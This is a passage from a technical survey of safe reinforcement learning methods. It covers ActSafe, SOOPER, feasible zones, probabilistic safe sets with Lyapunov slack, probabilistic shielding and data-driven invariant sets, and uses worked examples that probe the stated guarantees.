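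The second term makes the rule very strict. Suppose T is 100, C and L_f are 1, ω is 0.1, and the two policies' actions always differ by 0.01. D is then over 1,000, although no episode can cost more than 100. D falls to about 10 only if the actions differ by no more than 0.0001. As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement. The practical version drops D and accepts any policy whose highest expected cost under the plausible models is at most d. Vignola and colleagues, whose agent tests each policy on sampled models, use a similar criterion.

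Learning has two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the reward and runs the certified policy that should take it through the states and actions where its model is least certain. This lowers P for many policies at once and enlarges the certified set. In the second, the agent looks for the highest reward within that set.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, J(πₙ) ≤ d in every episode n. The limit on J is therefore d, and the chance that any episode's policy exceeds it is at most δ. The theorem assumes at least one policy known to be safe, a bound on the norm of f, known Lipschitz constants, known reward and cost functions, and normally distributed noise. A second part bounds the number of episodes before the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach. This bound grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length T, so doubling T multiplies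 the bound by at least 64.

With Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration on a simulated pendulum and ten on a cart with a pole. A version that used only the average prediction, without the uncertainty, violated the constraints, as did an exploration algorithm without a safety constraint. After exploration, both earned more reward than ActSafe.

As and colleagues also tested robots that learn from camera images, with an ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. A network with random initial weights provides no safe seed, so each agent first had 200,000 steps of practice in which violations did not count. After that, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On three harder tasks with rare rewards, it exceeded the limit once. The 200,000 steps were less than 5% of the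 data, but on a real robot they would have to take place where a crash does no harm.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Engineers often have a policy that is safe but not very good, perhaps from a simulator or recorded data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) builds its method, SOOPER, around such a *prior policy*. The agent follows its learned policy as long as it could still switch safely to the prior policy.

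At step t, let K_t be the cost of the episode so far. Let Q(s_t, a_t) be a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of taking the proposed action and following the prior policy from then on. The agent takes the action if

K_t + γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t) < d,

where γ is the discount factor, and otherwise acts according to the prior policy. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has spent 4. It may take an action with Q = 5. If that action costs 1 and the next proposal has Q = 5.5, the total would be 10.5, so the prior policy takes over.

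Q uses the model's average prediction but adds a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain. As more data reduce the penalty, the learned policy can run longer before the agent has to switch. The safe set of policies therefore grows without the agent having to list its members.

The learned policy trains on episodes simulated by the model. An episode ends whenever the rule would switch to the prior policy, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid switching when it can safely earn more itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states replaces ActSafe's separate exploration stage.

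Wendl and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within d in every episode. They assume known Lipschitz constants, a norm bound on f, normally distributed noise and a prior policy that meets the budget under every model plausible at the start. If the dynamics and policies are deterministic, the rule works because the agent takes an action only if the prior policy could finish the episode within the budget afterwards.

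With random motion, the switching rule alone does not guarantee this. Suppose the budget is 10 and following the prior policy from the start would cost nothing. A learned action leads with equal probability to a bad state, where the prior policy will cost 18, or to a good one, where it will cost nothing. The expected cost is 9, so the rule permits the action. In the bad state, the agent falls back on the prior policy and incurs the cost of 18. In the good state, it has incurred no cost so far, so the rule permits another learned action that costs 9. The average cost is 13.5, which exceeds the budget. The safety theorem therefore seems to need a further condition or a stricter rule. A stricter rule could subtract from the budget the full amount by which each learned action raises the expected cost above that of the prior policy. Each of the two actions would then use 9 of the budget of 10,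 so the agent would have to refuse the second.

In a second theorem, Wendl and colleagues bound the reward lost during learning. They add up how far each of N episodes falls short of the best safe policy, and prove that the sum grows no faster than Γ^{7/2}√N, where Γ is the most information that the data could yield about f. If Γ grows slowly with N, as it does for very smooth dynamics, the average loss per episode approaches zero. ActSafe's theorem covers only the policy found at the end, and its agent may earn almost no reward while it explores.

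The experiments used ensembles of neural networks, whose intervals are estimates. On five simulated tasks, the prior policies came from a simulator with slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER's average cost, measured over 128 episodes at a time, stayed within the budget throughout training on all five. Its reward was at least about as high as that of any other method that stayed within the budget.

Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled car to drive around three tyres to a target, with 60 control decisions per second. Over five training runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of its prior policy and kept its average cost within the budget throughout. This is better evidence than another simulation, since the real car had delays and disturbances that the simulator did not capture. However, the experiment covers only one task, and the car had a prior policy that already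 worked.

### The largest region that exploration can reach

Berkenkamp's method can only certify level sets of the Lyapunov function it uses, even when the true safe region has another shape. SOOPER depends similarly on its prior policy. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask how far an agent could expand the safe region without such restrictions.

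The model gives a set of possible next states for each state-action pair. A *feasible zone* is a set of these pairs in which every state meets the constraint and every possible next state is also in the zone, paired with at least one action. An agent that stays in the zone can therefore keep acting forever without violating the constraint. The algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between two operations.

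The method first computes the largest feasible zone under the current model. Then it removes as many possible next states from the model as it can. Inside the zone, the agent tries every state-action pair and keeps only the outcome it observes, since the motion is deterministic. Outside the zone, the Lipschitz constant L rules out some outcomes. Suppose positions lie on a line, L is 1, and the agent has seen an action take it from 5 to 6. From 7, the same action must end within 2 of 6, so if the model allowed anything from 5 to 11, only 5 to 8 remains.

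The less uncertain model can give a larger zone, which lets the agent collect more data. Yang and colleagues prove that the model never becomes less certain and the zone never shrinks. The model and the zone reach an *equilibrium* when both stop changing, and the agent then cannot safely learn more under the same assumptions. On a finite grid, this happens after finitely many rounds.

Removing every impossible outcome would require solving a version of the clique problem, which has no known efficient algorithm. The practical version compares outcomes two pairs at a time. It removes only impossible outcomes, so it stays safe, but it may stop before reaching the true equilibrium.

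The algorithm is guaranteed to have no violations if the initial model includes the true outcome of every action and L is not too low. This guarantee does not involve δ, α or d. There were also no violations in the simulations. The table shows what share of the largest zone under the true dynamics the algorithm found. The double integrator is an object on a line that the agent speeds up or slows down, and the unicycle has to steer around an obstacle.

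| Task | Setting | Rounds | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | L = 1.73, the true value | 8 | 100% |
| | L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| | L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| | L = 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |
| | L = 1.73, smaller area known at the start | 2 | 0.44% |
| Pendulum | L = 3.00 | 14 | 52.05% |
| | L = 4.00 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Unicycle | L = 3.00 | 10 | 95.78% |

On the double integrator, raising L from 1.90 to 2.00 reduced the share from 100% to about 1%. Each expansion of the zone provides the data for the next, so if one round of data does not rule out enough outcomes to enlarge the zone, the process ends. A small seed can also stop growth early. When the agent knew the exact dynamics within a distance of 1 from the goal instead of 2, the zone barely grew. For the pendulum, Yang and colleagues cannot say whether no method could have reached the missing half or their approximation stopped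 too early.

One proposal is to start with a high L and lower it until the safe region grows, without going below the true value. But the agent does not know the true value, and the region would also grow if L were too low.

A round also takes far more data here than in SafeOpt, where a round is a single measurement. The double integrator has 6,355 state-action pairs, and the agent must try every pair in its zone, so eight rounds can take thousands of trials. Yang and colleagues assume that each trial can start from any state the agent chooses, which is again difficult with a real machine.

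## Growing the set of states with a tolerable probability of failure

Yang and colleagues admit a state to their feasible zone only if no outcome the model allows can lead to a violation. When motion is random, this zone can be empty. For example, a drone in gusty wind may have a small chance of hitting a wall wherever it hovers. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) instead include the failure tolerance α in their definition of the safe set. Their agent starts from a known policy and enlarges the set without a model of the motion.

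### A set defined by the tolerance

Let p_π(s) be the probability that an agent starting in s and following π visits at least one unsafe state before the episode ends:

p_π(s) = P(g(s_t) < h for some t | s₁ = s, π).

The *probabilistic safe set* of the policy π contains the states where this probability is within the tolerance, and the maximal set contains those where some policy achieves this:

S_π(α) = {s : p_π(s) ≤ α} and S*(α) = {s : min_π p_π(s) ≤ α}.

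Suppose a rover has to drive home over ice, and on each icy square it has a 5% chance of sliding into a ditch. A route over four icy squares fails with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, and a route over five with probability 23%. With α = 0.2, the maximal set consists of the squares from which the rover can get home by crossing at most four icy squares. With α = 0.1, the limit is two. The set operators of Shinde and colleagues would keep the rover off the ice, because a slide into the ditch is possible.

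A state belongs to the set if an episode starting there has a tolerable probability of failure, but the agent may leave the set later in the episode. For example, from a state with a failure probability of 10%, the agent might move to a state with a failure probability of 50% one time in five, and otherwise to a state with no chance of failure.

Ordinary learning algorithms estimate expected sums of costs, so Huh and Yang write p_π as such a sum. Let c(s) be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. A flag x_t is 1 if there was no violation before step t, and 0 otherwise. Then

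p_π(s) = E[x₁c(s₁) + x₂c(s₂) + …].

If an episode has violations at steps 4, 5 and 9, the sum is 1, because the flag drops to 0 after step 4. Without the flag, the sum would be 3. The flag depends on the past, so it has to be part of the state. It updates as x_{t+1} = x_t(1 − c(s_t)).

A tolerated failure probability of α is now a limit of α on the expected cost. This limit is exact, whereas limiting the expected number of violations to α would be stricter than necessary. Huh and Yang credit the sum to Summers and Lygeros, who used it in 2010 for systems with known dynamics. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) had already brought the sum and the flag into reinforcement learning, and it introduced the method that Huh and Yang use to keep the set from shrinking.

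### A bound that does not rise on average

Suppose an agent following a policy π_k is about to switch to a new one. Every state in S_{π_k}(α) should remain in the set under the new policy, and the agent should verify this before switching. Chow and colleagues give a condition that it can check one state at a time.

Let L be a function that is never negative, equals 1 in unsafe states and equals 0 wherever an episode ends safely. The new policy π must satisfy

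E[L(next state) | s, π] ≤ L(s) for every safe state s.

L is again a Lyapunov function, but it may rise after some outcomes as long as it does not rise on average. The function v of Berkenkamp and colleagues had to fall at every step to prove that a state lay in the region of attraction.

To see why the condition works, follow the agent from s₁ until its first violation or the end of the episode, whichever comes first. Since L does not rise on average at any step,

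L(s₁) ≥ E[L(s₂)] ≥ E[L(s₃)] ≥ … ≥ E[L(last state)] = p_π(s₁).

The last equality holds because L is 1 in the last state if there was a violation and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of a violation. The argument assumes that every episode ends after a finite number of steps.

L(s) is therefore an upper bound on the failure probability from s. If L is at most α throughout S_{π_k}(α), the new policy fails with probability at most α from each of those states. The new policy's set then contains all of them and may contain others.

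### Slack for each step

One candidate for L is p_k, the failure probability under the current policy. But then the new policy may not be more dangerous than the old one from any state, even if the old one fails 1% of the time and the tolerance is 20%. Chow and colleagues make use of the unspent part of the budget by adding a small constant η for each step:

L_k(s) = p_k(s) + η τ_k(s).

Here τ_k(s) is the expected number of steps under π_k until the episode ends or the first violation occurs. Under the current policy, L_k falls by η on average at each step. The new policy can therefore choose actions that leave L_k higher by η, on average, than the current policy's actions would.

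The constant η is the *slack*. Chow and colleagues consider a single starting state and set η to its unused budget divided by its expected number of steps. Huh and Yang need L_k to stay at or below α in the whole set, so they take the smallest such ratio:

η = the minimum of (α − p_k(s)) / τ_k(s) over all s in S_{π_k}(α).

Suppose α is 0.2 and the agent usually starts in a state with a failure probability of 0.05 and 30 steps to go. That state alone would allow a slack of 0.005. But if the set also contains a state with a failure probability of 0.19 and 20 steps to go, the slack is 0.0005 everywhere. One state with a failure probability of exactly α reduces it to zero. Since a growing set is likely to include states close to the limit, the agent may have little room to explore once the set has grown.

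The slack does not have to be the same in every state. Chow and colleagues also looked for the uneven distribution with the largest total slack, and found that it gives all of the slack to the state that the current policy visits least.

### A gap in the printed proposition

Huh and Yang state the result about the growing set as a proposition, but the condition printed there is too weak. It requires only that

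E[L(next state) | s, π] ≤ α for every s in S_{π_k}(α).

This would let the agent use the full tolerance in one state and then use it again in the next. In an example with α = 0.2, an episode has two steps, the first in state A and the second in state B. In each state, one action is harmless and the other always causes a violation. The current policy always chooses the harmless action, so p_k is 0 in both states. Two steps remain from A and one from B, so the slack is 0.1, and L_k is 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B.

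If the new policy chooses the harmful action with probability 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B, the expected next value of L_k is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 in A and 0.2 in B. Both are within α, so the policy satisfies the printed condition. But its failure probability from A is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so A is no longer in the set.

The condition with L_k(s) on the right rejects this policy because the limit in B is 0.1, not 0.2. If the agent chooses the harmful action with probability 0.1 in both states, it fails from A with probability 0.19, which is acceptable. Huh and Yang use the correct condition in their proof and in the algorithm's update rule, so the mistake affects the wording of the proposition but not the method.

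### The safest policy and the most dangerous one allowed

The agent learns p_k and τ_k from experience by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate for each state-action pair. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the last pair a little towards the estimate for the state the agent has reached. All estimates of the failure probability start close to 1, so the agent treats every state as dangerous until experience lowers its estimate. A state joins the set when its estimate falls to α or below.

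This method uses no confidence intervals and has no certificate error δ. Its guarantee holds if the estimates are exact, but errors in learned estimates can put dangerous states into the set.

Huh and Yang's agent keeps two policies. It uses one, the safest policy, to decide which states belong to the set. In each state, this policy uses the action probabilities that minimise the expected next value of p_k, subject to the condition on L_k.

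With exact values, the safest policy does not need that condition. In every state, the current policy's expected next value equals p_k(s), so the policy that minimises this value achieves p_k(s) or less. That makes p_k a valid choice of L, and the failure probability cannot rise in any state. Slack is useful when the agent is optimising for something other than the lowest failure probability, such as high reward in the work of Chow and colleagues.

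The safest policy avoids unvisited states because their estimated failure probabilities are still close to 1, and those estimates will not change while the agent avoids them. To gather information, Huh and Yang use a second policy, the *exploratory policy*, which maximises the estimated failure probability under the same condition on L_k. It takes the agent to the border of the set and sometimes beyond.

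SafeOpt certifies a state from measurements made elsewhere before visiting it, whereas Huh and Yang's agent learns that a state is safe by entering it and coming back. Some of these visits end in a violation, and the tolerance limits how often. Unvisited states and states known to be dangerous both have estimates close to 1, so the exploratory policy cannot distinguish them and may use up part of the tolerance on visits that provide no new information.

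#### Stepping out of a corridor

Huh and Yang illustrate the idea with a corridor of five squares, a to e, and a tolerance of 0.1. The agent knows from experience that it can safely move left from a, b or c. It has never visited d or e and counts a visit to either as a failure. In square c, it moves right with probability 0.1 and left otherwise. Huh and Yang conclude that the agent's failure probability is at most 0.1. If it reaches d and returns safely, it can correct its estimate and add d to the set.

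The conclusion is correct if the agent passes through c only once per episode. If it visits c five times, steps out with probability 0.1 each time, and d is unsafe, the failure probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

The condition on L_k would not allow this. Suppose that the episode ends when the agent moves left from a. The policy that always moves left then needs one step from a, two from b and three from c. The slack is 0.1/3, and L_k is 0.033 in a, 0.067 in b and 0.1 in c. The agent may move right from c with probability q only if

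q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.067 ≤ 0.1,

which limits q to about 3.6%. The condition also allows the agent to turn around and move right from a and b half of the time, so it may visit c repeatedly. If it uses all of these limits in full, its failure probability from c is exactly 10%. With the same turns but a 10% chance of stepping out at every visit to c, the failure probability would be 25%.

The limit applies afresh to each episode, so failures still add up over a long period of training.

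### What the 2018 and 2020 tests found

Chow and colleagues tested their method on a 25 by 25 grid with obstacles, where one move in twenty went in a random direction. The agent had to reach a goal while keeping the average number of obstacles it passed through within a limit of either one or five. It started with a random policy and used a neural network to learn from either its position or an image of the map. Once the agent had found a policy within the limit, its later policies stayed within it. The common method of subtracting a weighted cost from the reward often got less reward and exceeded the limit more easily. Chow and colleagues prove that the policies their method allows include the best one only if the starting policy is already close to the best, which is hard to check.

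Huh and Yang used a tolerance of 0.2 and measured how much of the maximal set the agent found. Their first task was a double integrator, in which the agent had to keep a moving object's position between −1 and 1 and its speed below 0.5. At each step, the motor had a 50% chance of pushing with full force in the chosen direction, however gentle the command.

The agent updated its policy 100 times, each time after a million steps of experience. Averaged over 20 runs, the version with an exploratory policy found 44% of the true set. Ordinary Q-learning, which also minimised the failure probability but had no exploratory policy or condition on L_k, found 34%. In the best runs, the share of states wrongly included in the estimated set was only about 5% higher with the exploratory policy.

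The gain was largest early in training and then faded, because the agent reached the border less often as the set grew. After 100 million steps, over half of the true set was still missing, although the task has only two dimensions. All the methods stayed within the tolerance, including the one with no safety condition, so the test is evidence that the exploratory policy finds more safe states but not that the Lyapunov condition makes training safer. Huh and Yang add that episodes had a time limit, which gave the agent less time to commit a violation.

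The second task, Reacher, used a simulated two-jointed arm whose tip had to stay inside a strip. Neural networks replaced the tables. Over ten runs, the agent with an exploratory policy wrongly classed an average of 4.1% of all states as safe, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary method. The figure was 5.2% for a version that had the condition on L_k but no exploratory policy. According to Huh and Yang, that version's penalty for breaking the condition made its overall performance worse.

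The agent in the Reacher test differed from the theoretical one in several ways. The condition on L_k became a penalty, which was left out for the safest policy to save computing time. During the first half of training, the agent switched at random between its two policies, with the exploratory one gradually replacing the other. It also returned to the safest policy whenever fewer than 80% of the last 100 episodes had been safe. Any safety in training came partly from this last rule, which reacts to failures after they happen and which the theorem does not cover.

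Results with the exploratory policy varied widely between runs. The best run found 77.7% of the true set, 13.4% above the ordinary method's best. Huh and Yang suggest training several times and keeping the best result. On a real robot, repeated training would multiply the failures, and engineers could not pick the best run in the same way because they would not know the true set.

The exploratory policy moves towards dangerous states whether or not the states beyond the border are useful. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that evaluates the safety of each state under the policy that collects the most reward, so the safe set should grow first towards high rewards and only later towards the maximal safe set. In a simulation of a pendulum on a cart, with a reward for moving the cart in one direction, the set did grow in that direction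 first. The paper presents the general claim as a theoretical expectation. Its set contains the states with a positive safety value, rather than those with a tolerable probability of failure.

### Carrying the remaining tolerance along

A constant slack spreads the tolerance evenly over an episode, although the agent may need most of it at one particular moment. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide where to spend it. They add a number q to the state, which is the failure probability that the agent may still use. It starts at the overall tolerance, α. Whenever the agent acts, it also chooses a new level q′ for each possible next state, under two conditions:

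E[q′(next state)] ≤ q and q′(s′) ≥ β(s′).

β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s′. The first condition is the one that Chow and colleagues place on L, with q in the place of L(s). The second prevents the agent from promising a level of safety that is impossible to achieve.

In the corridor, an agent in square c with q = 0.1 could step out with probability 0.1. It would assign levels of 1 to d and 0 to b, which average to 0.1. If it then moved left to b, it would have no tolerance left and could not step out later in that episode. Whether the agent can step out therefore depends on how much tolerance it has already used, which a function of the corridor square alone cannot represent.

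These restrictions form a *shield*, a filter that keeps the learner from taking uncertified actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the agent can run inside the shield, during training or later, keeps the failure probability within α. They also prove that the best policy inside the shield comes close to the best safe policy overall if β is accurate. The usual algorithm for computing β starts from zero and works upwards, so it understates the danger if it stops early. They instead use algorithms that approach the value from above.

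The method requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety. Engineers can use them to compute the maximal probabilistic safe set before training, so the agent does not need to enlarge it.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) drop this requirement in *ProSh*. ProSh replaces β with a learned estimate of the lowest achievable cost, and its budget is an expected cost d. Suppose the agent has 0.2 of its budget left, the actions it proposes would use 0.4 on average, and the safest action would use 0.1. The shield then follows the proposal with probability 1/3 and takes the safest action with probability 2/3, which uses 0.2 on average. If even the safest action would exceed the remaining budget, the agent takes it anyway.

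Mixing actions in this way can be better than forbidding the risky ones. In an example from the paper, a risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a second action has zero reward and zero cost, and the budget is 0.5. The best policy within the budget picks each action with probability 0.5 and earns an average reward of 0.5. With a shield that blocks every action whose cost could exceed the budget, the agent would earn nothing.

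Chow and colleagues define the allowed policies relative to a safe reference policy, whereas ProSh, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, learns its fallback together with the main policy. ProSh's bound on the expected cost during training depends only on how accurate its learned cost estimate is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report far fewer cost violations than with other methods, even early in training. Their proof that the shield preserves the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

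### Certifying a control before trying it

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) use the idea behind SafeOpt in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*. Their agent does not know the dynamics, and it grows a set of controls, such as steering programs for a drone in wind, instead of a set of states. It repeatedly runs a control that it knows to be safe and estimates the probability of being in a safe state at each moment. Controls with similar settings should have similar probabilities, so the agent can compute a lower bound on this probability for controls it has never tried. Like SafeOpt, it needs a bound on the norm of the safety function.

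The agent also learns the probability that a run ends in a region from which the system can restart. It adds a control to the set if the lower bounds on both probabilities are high enough, then tries the certified control it is least certain about. Unlike Huh and Yang's agent, it doesn't need to enter a doubtful region to find out whether the region is safe.

However, the safety level in this method is weaker than a failure tolerance. For a run of length T, it is the lowest probability of being safe at any single moment:

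min over t ≤ T of P(g(s_t) ≥ h) ≥ 1 − ε.

Like a limit at every step, this allows a violation in every run, as long as the violations come at different moments in different runs. Brogat-Motte and colleagues work in continuous time, where a run has infinitely many moments, so Boole's inequality gives no useful bound for the whole run.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) limits the probability of a violation over the whole run when the dynamics are unknown. It separates verifying that a given policy meets the tolerance from finding a policy that meets it and earns high reward. The search can be approximate, since a policy may earn somewhat less than the best one, but the chosen policy's safety must be verified at the stated tolerance.

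## Probabilistic invariant sets and why they need fresh data

An agent that starts in the probabilistic safe set may leave it after a few steps, and its chance of failure can then be far above the tolerance. A set meant to serve as a boundary needs a stronger property: the agent must be able to stay inside it with at least a chosen probability. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) defines such a set and shows how to compute it when the transition probabilities are known. If an agent instead estimates the set from data, the same data it uses to choose the set also make that set look safer than it is. SafeOpt does not have this problem.

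### Staying inside the set

Let Ω be a set of safe states and N a number of steps (here N does not count violations). Ω is a *probabilistic controlled invariant set* if, from every state s₀ in Ω, some policy achieves

P(s₁, …, s_N are all in Ω) ≥ 1 − α.

The probabilistic safe set has a weaker condition, requiring only that s₁, …, s_N are all safe. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) defines probabilistic safety this way, as the probability of staying in a predefined safe set for a number of steps. With an invariant set, even a step from Ω to a safe state outside it counts as a failure. The tolerance α therefore limits the probability of leaving Ω, which is at least as high as the probability of a violation.

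In return, an agent that has stayed inside Ω for N steps can stay for another N steps with probability 1 − α, whereas one that has only avoided unsafe states for N steps may be one step from entering one.

Gao and colleagues give the example of a room that must stay between 23°C and 28°C. Sunlight and people disturb the temperature by a normally distributed amount every minute. From any temperature in the range, the best policy keeps the room there for 50 minutes with probability at least 0.98, so the range is an invariant set for N = 50 and α = 0.02. Because the disturbances have no upper limit, no controller could guarantee that the room stays in the range for even one minute.

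### Working backwards through three squares

Let z_j(s) be the highest probability of staying in Ω from step j to step N, given that the agent is in s at step j. At the last step, z_N(s) is 1 in Ω and 0 elsewhere. For earlier steps,

z_j(s) = the maximum over actions a of E[z_{j+1}(next state) | s, a] for s in Ω,

and z_j(s) = 0 outside Ω.

Suppose a rover is on one of three safe squares, A, B and C, near a ditch. In A, its only action keeps it in A with probability 0.9 and takes it to C with probability 0.1. In B, it can drive left, which takes it to A with probability 0.95 and otherwise into the ditch, or right, which always takes it to C. In C, its only action takes it to B with probability 0.7 and into the ditch with probability 0.3. The table shows the calculation for N = 2 and two choices of Ω.

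| Square | z₂, Ω = {A, B, C} | z₁ | z₀ | z₂, Ω = {A, B} | z₁ | z₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| C | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With all three squares in Ω, the best action in B depends on how many steps remain. With one step left, the rover should drive right, because C is safe. With two steps left, it should drive left, because if it drove right, it would then have to leave C and might end up in the ditch.

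If α is 0.1, the rover can avoid the ditch for two steps with probability at least 0.9 from A and B, but not from C. But {A, B} is not an invariant set, because a rover that starts in A slips to C within two steps with probability 0.19. The values for A and B in the last column are both below 0.9, so both squares are removed and no invariant set exists for this tolerance. If α is 0.2, both squares meet the threshold of 0.8 and {A, B} is invariant.

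Stay(Ω) denotes the set of states s in Ω with z₀(s) ≥ 1 − α. Ω is invariant exactly when Stay(Ω) = Ω. Gao and colleagues start with all the safe states and apply Stay repeatedly until no more states drop out. They prove that the result, if it is not empty, is the largest invariant set. With finitely many states, the search ends after finitely many rounds.

### The same calculation from data

In April 2026, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) published *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, in which the agent does not know the transition probabilities. They assume that, for every set of states Y,

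P(next state is in Y | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) ν₁(Y) + φ₂(s, a) ν₂(Y) + …

The designers know the *features* φ₁, φ₂, …, and the agent has to learn about ν₁, ν₂, …, which are the same for all states and actions. In the simplest case, each ν is a fixed distribution over next states, and an action mixes these distributions using the features as weights. With one feature for each state-action pair, the model fits any finite problem exactly, but the agent learns nothing about one pair from data about another. With fewer features, the agent can generalise between pairs, provided that the features are the right ones.

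This assumption turns the backward recursion into a series of regressions. For any function z with values between 0 and 1, the average of z(next state) is a weighted sum of the features, θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …, and the weights θ do not depend on s or a. For a given Ω, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. Set z̃_N(s) to 1 in Ω and to 0 elsewhere.
2. Starting with stage j = N − 1, take a set of recorded moves reserved for that stage, and look up z̃_{j+1} at the state where each move ended.
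3. Fit the weights θ̂_j to these values by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights.
4. Compute the lower bound ℓ_j(s, a) = θ̂_j · φ(s, a) − β_j σ_j(s, a).
5. In Ω, set z̃_j(s) to the highest ℓ_j(s, a) of any action, or to 0 or 1 if it lies outside that range. Outside Ω, set it to 0. Then go back one stage, until j = 0.

The states with z̃₀(s) ≥ 1 − α pass. Call this set Stay_low(Ω).

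The spread σ_j is √(φᵀ V⁻¹ φ), where V is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded moves. It is large for actions whose features the data hardly cover. For example, if the only feature always equals 1, β is 2.5 and all 99 recorded moves ended in Ω, then the estimate is 99/100 and σ_j is 1/√100, so the lower bound is 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74. With 2,499 such moves it is about 0.95. These bounds are for one stage, and a second stage with equally good data starts from 0.95 and subtracts another margin, which lowers the bound to just under 0.90. A longer horizon therefore needs more data at every stage to keep the same bound.

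Each bound ℓ_j must hold for all states and actions together with probability at least 1 − δ_j, and the errors δ₀, …, δ_{N−1} may add up to at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and N = 5, each stage could have an error of 0.01. By Boole's inequality, all the bounds then hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case z̃_j never exceeds z_j. This is true at step N, where the two are equal. If it is true at step j + 1, the average of z̃_{j+1} is no higher than the average of z_{j+1}, and ℓ_j is lower still. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed Ω,

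P(Stay_low(Ω) ⊆ Stay(Ω)) ≥ 1 − δ.

Such an operator is called *conservative* because it may reject good states but, with this probability, accepts no bad ones. Each stage needs its own independent data because the values in step 2 come from the later stages. If the agent reused the same moves at every stage, a lucky outcome could raise both z̃_{j+1} and the estimate of its average.

### A set that passes its own test

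The theorem covers one set Ω, chosen without looking at the data. Engineers sometimes have such a set. For example, *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu and Ong, 2026) uses sampled disturbances to decide whether a system will stay within a prescribed safe set for a finite time. But a method that grows a safe set has to find that set.

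Hashimoto and colleagues use the same search as Gao and colleagues, but with Stay_low in place of Stay. Each search starts with all the safe states and removes those that fail the test. The set grows from one search to the next because more data give smaller margins, so fewer states fail. A search ends when Stay_low(Ω) = Ω, so the final set always passes the test on the data used to select it, and passing is therefore not evidence that the set is invariant.

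Suppose the tolerance is 10%, and there are 100 candidate sets, each of which the agent would leave with probability 11%, so all of them are unacceptable. A test accepts a set if the agent stays inside it in all 29 runs. A candidate chosen in advance passes with probability 0.89²⁹, or 3.4%, so the certificate error is below 5%. But if the agent tests all 100 candidates with separate runs and picks one that passes, the chance that it certifies an unacceptable set is 1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰, or about 97%.

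In a real search, the candidates overlap and the agent tests them on the same data, so the chance of error may be much lower. But the theorem does not bound that chance.

SafeOpt can choose its set from its own measurements because its intervals for g hold for all states and rounds at once, so they remain true whichever set the agent picks. Here, a different Ω changes the values that the agent looks up in step 2, and therefore the regression. The probability of 1 − δ applies to each Ω separately.

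### One set of data to propose, another to test

The remedy is to split the data. The agent uses the *growing data* to search for a larger set. It then computes Stay_low once for that set, using independent *certification data*, and accepts the set only if every state in it passes. Because the set was chosen without the certification data, it is fixed with respect to that data, and the theorem applies. In the example with 100 candidates, the chosen set would have to survive another 29 runs, which has a probability of 3.4%.

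Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a set which passes is invariant with probability at least 1 − δ, meaning that a wrong set passes with probability at most δ. The fraction of accepted sets that are wrong can still exceed δ. If the search produces only wrong sets, for example, every accepted set is wrong. Each further round also needs fresh certification data and adds to the total chance of error.

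Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues (2026) use a similar split in *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, on systems that include a simple walking model. Their algorithm draws 2,000 random states from a candidate set, simulates one step from each, and fits a smaller set around those that stay inside. In one test, the search stopped when an upper bound on the chance of leaving reached 0.0103, which required all 2,000 states to stay inside. A fresh sample from the final set then gave an average bound of 0.0111 over ten trials, so at least one state left in some trials. The difference is small, but only the second figure is a valid bound. That bound applies to a state drawn at random from the set, whereas the definition of Gao and colleagues covers every state.

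#### Keeping the old set

Hashimoto and colleagues' agent also accepts a new set only if it contains the old one. This optional rule is meant to stop noise in the data from shrinking the set. But if the old set wrongly includes bad states, a larger set that contains them will probably fail its test, so the agent will keep using the old one.

Another option is to keep the union of the two sets. Gao and colleagues prove that the union of two invariant sets with the same N and α is also invariant, because from each state the agent can follow the policy that keeps it in the set it started from. The intersection need not be invariant, since the two policies may differ.

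#### Who collects the certification data

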